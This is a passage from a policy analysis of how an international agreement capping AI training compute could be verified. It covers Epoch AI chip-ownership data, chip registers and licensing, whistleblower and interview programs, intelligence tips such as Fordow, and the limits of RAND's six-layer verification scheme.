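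This rapid progress is weak evidence of how easily a state could hide a site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the group finds data centers mainly through company announcements, news, databases and social media, then studies the pictures. A secret site would appear in none of these sources. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch expects to miss some obscure sites even when nobody is hiding them. Many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

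The ownership figures also have limits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines chip companies' reported revenue with analysts' estimates and news reports. It shows who owns the chips but not where they are, and counts rented chips under the cloud company instead of the developer using them. Its Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips. The owners of many chips are known largely because a few big American companies bought most of the chips. According to Epoch AI, five companies owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025.

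Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, Epoch assigns 1.12 million to China as a single block and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in only about three days.

Foreign sales records will become less useful to an American monitor as China makes more of its own chips. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at one data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users. No foreign seller would have a record of those chips. For now, Huawei's output depends heavily on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in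 2026, according to Epoch AI, which expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Tracking memory imports can therefore help a monitor estimate Chinese chip production today, but will help less as Chinese factories make more memory.

### What chip tracking would have to achieve

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over hunting for secret data centers, because developers may soon be able to train one model across many small sites. Inspectors would have to count the chips at declared sites and follow every new chip from the factory.

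Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because the industry is concentrated. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. But the study doesn't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Records in Taiwan and the Netherlands don't cover chips from Chinese factories, so China would have to admit inspectors to those factories. China would also have trouble relying on records from Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory.

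The accuracy required depends on the cap. About 8,000 H100s running for a year would perform 10²⁶ operations, and about 80 would perform 10²⁴. If China has 1.12 million H100-equivalents, the monitor could fail to account for no more than 0.7 percent of them under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, and 0.007 percent under a cap of 10²⁴.

RAND's team suggests checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips until the end of their lives. If 8,000 of the 1.12 million chips were missing, about 420 checks would give a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one of them. If 80 were missing, it would take about 42,000 checks. The sample can include only registered chips, so it would miss any that a factory never reported or that smugglers brought in. Inspectors would also need to watch old chips being destroyed. If owners reported scrapping 1 percent of their chips a year but secretly kept them running,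 they would have about 11,000 unmonitored chips after one year.

Monitoring could push work toward unmonitored chips, and a reader of the working draft expected exact replay to do so. Equipment that added a few percent to the cost of a data center probably wouldn't justify building a secret one, but having to wait for approval of every update, or to run chips much more slowly, might justify it.

Some ways around a chip register could be legal. RAND's team suggests exempting people who own few chips, but if the exemption also covered small sites, a company could split a training run among them, as in Rahman's simulation. Developers might also move to gaming cards and ordinary processors, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. To close these routes, a register would have to count all the chips each company owns or rents,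 cover the countries that host rented chips, and include new types of chip as they become useful for AI.

A stronger version would slow chips down unless they regularly received a signed licence, making unregistered chips useless. RAND's team suggests that the host could issue the licences itself, from a few machines whose messages the monitor could watch, so that the monitor would see which chips were running but couldn't shut them down remotely. This depends on chips that a state can't tamper with, which nobody has yet made.

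### Spies, whistleblowers and interviews

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the host's consent. The IAEA has often learned of secret nuclear work from national agencies, according to RAND's team. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. American officials said they had been watching the plant for years. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days before the announcement.

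A government with intelligence about a violation still has to persuade other governments, and publishing the evidence may expose the source. A third state that depends on American intelligence about China, or Chinese intelligence about America, also cannot know what the supplier left out. In practice, a tip serves to justify an inspection, which the host can refuse, particularly if the building belongs to its army.

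A state can hide a project from spies by using a small, carefully chosen team and keeping the project off outside networks. Secrets are harder to keep when many people know them. If each person in a secret project has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is about 8 percent with 500 people and about 90 percent with 20.

Large AI projects have needed hundreds of people. Meta named 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. A secret data center would also involve builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. But AI agents now do much of the engineering, and RAND's team acknowledges that automation could make whistleblowers less useful by reducing the number of people who know about a project.

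One proposed whistleblower program assumes that the host watches its employees' screens and phones. The host would have to send staff regularly to a nearby office guarded by the monitor. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. There, on a screen that neither government's representative could see, employees could read the host's declarations about their own work. Someone who had spent March training a large model would notice if the declaration listed the chips as idle that month. Cash rewards could encourage people to speak, but the monitor should pay only for reports it can confirm, or it will attract false ones.

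Interviews could expose a violation through employees' mistakes, even if none of them dared to report it. The monitor would question employees about a narrow, agreed list of topics and look for contradictions between their accounts. A host could coach them or send impostors. To detect impostors, the monitor could test whether people knew what someone in their job should know, and check them against public records such as research papers. RAND's team says that reliable lie detection would strengthen interviews, but advises against developing it because governments could abuse it.

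### Six layers under one government

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines these methods with the equipment described earlier into six "largely independent" layers:

1. security features in the AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors for power and other physical signals
4. whistleblower programs
5. interviews
6. national intelligence

A fully developed layer would be able to catch any large violation by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

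Suppose a verification system has six layers, each with an even chance of missing a violation. If their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it only once in 64 times, while a single trusted device that worked 90 percent of the time would miss it once in ten. But if there is also a 30 percent chance that the host can defeat every layer with the same preparations, the chance of missing the violation rises to about 31 percent, and adding a seventh layer of the same kind would hardly change it.

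Such shared failures are likely when one government controls the people, buildings and networks. Moving the work to an undeclared site avoids both the taps and the sensors. The only technical layers left are chip tracking and chips or servers that won't run without approval. Whistleblower programs, interviews and spy recruitment all depend on the same employees, so a security service that picks a few loyal people and threatens their families weakens all three. For a hidden site, the six layers are closer to three: counting chips, persuading people to talk, and watching from outside.

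The RAND report makes a good argument in the other direction, that defeating one layer can expose the host to another. A state that wants to forge a chip's signatures needs specialists, and one expert interviewed for the report estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A monitor could try to give most people in such a small field a chance to report an attempt. Altering a chip's design involves even more people, since manufacturers normally require several approvals and test the results. The argument is weaker for a government whose intelligence services already employ such specialists, because their work requires secrecy.

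The layers would also work better in the United States than in China. A Chinese monitor would learn a lot about Virginia from company accounts, building permits and employees who talk to reporters. The report about DeepSeek's chips shows that plans leak in China too, but an American monitor would have to depend much more on satellites, chip counts and spies.
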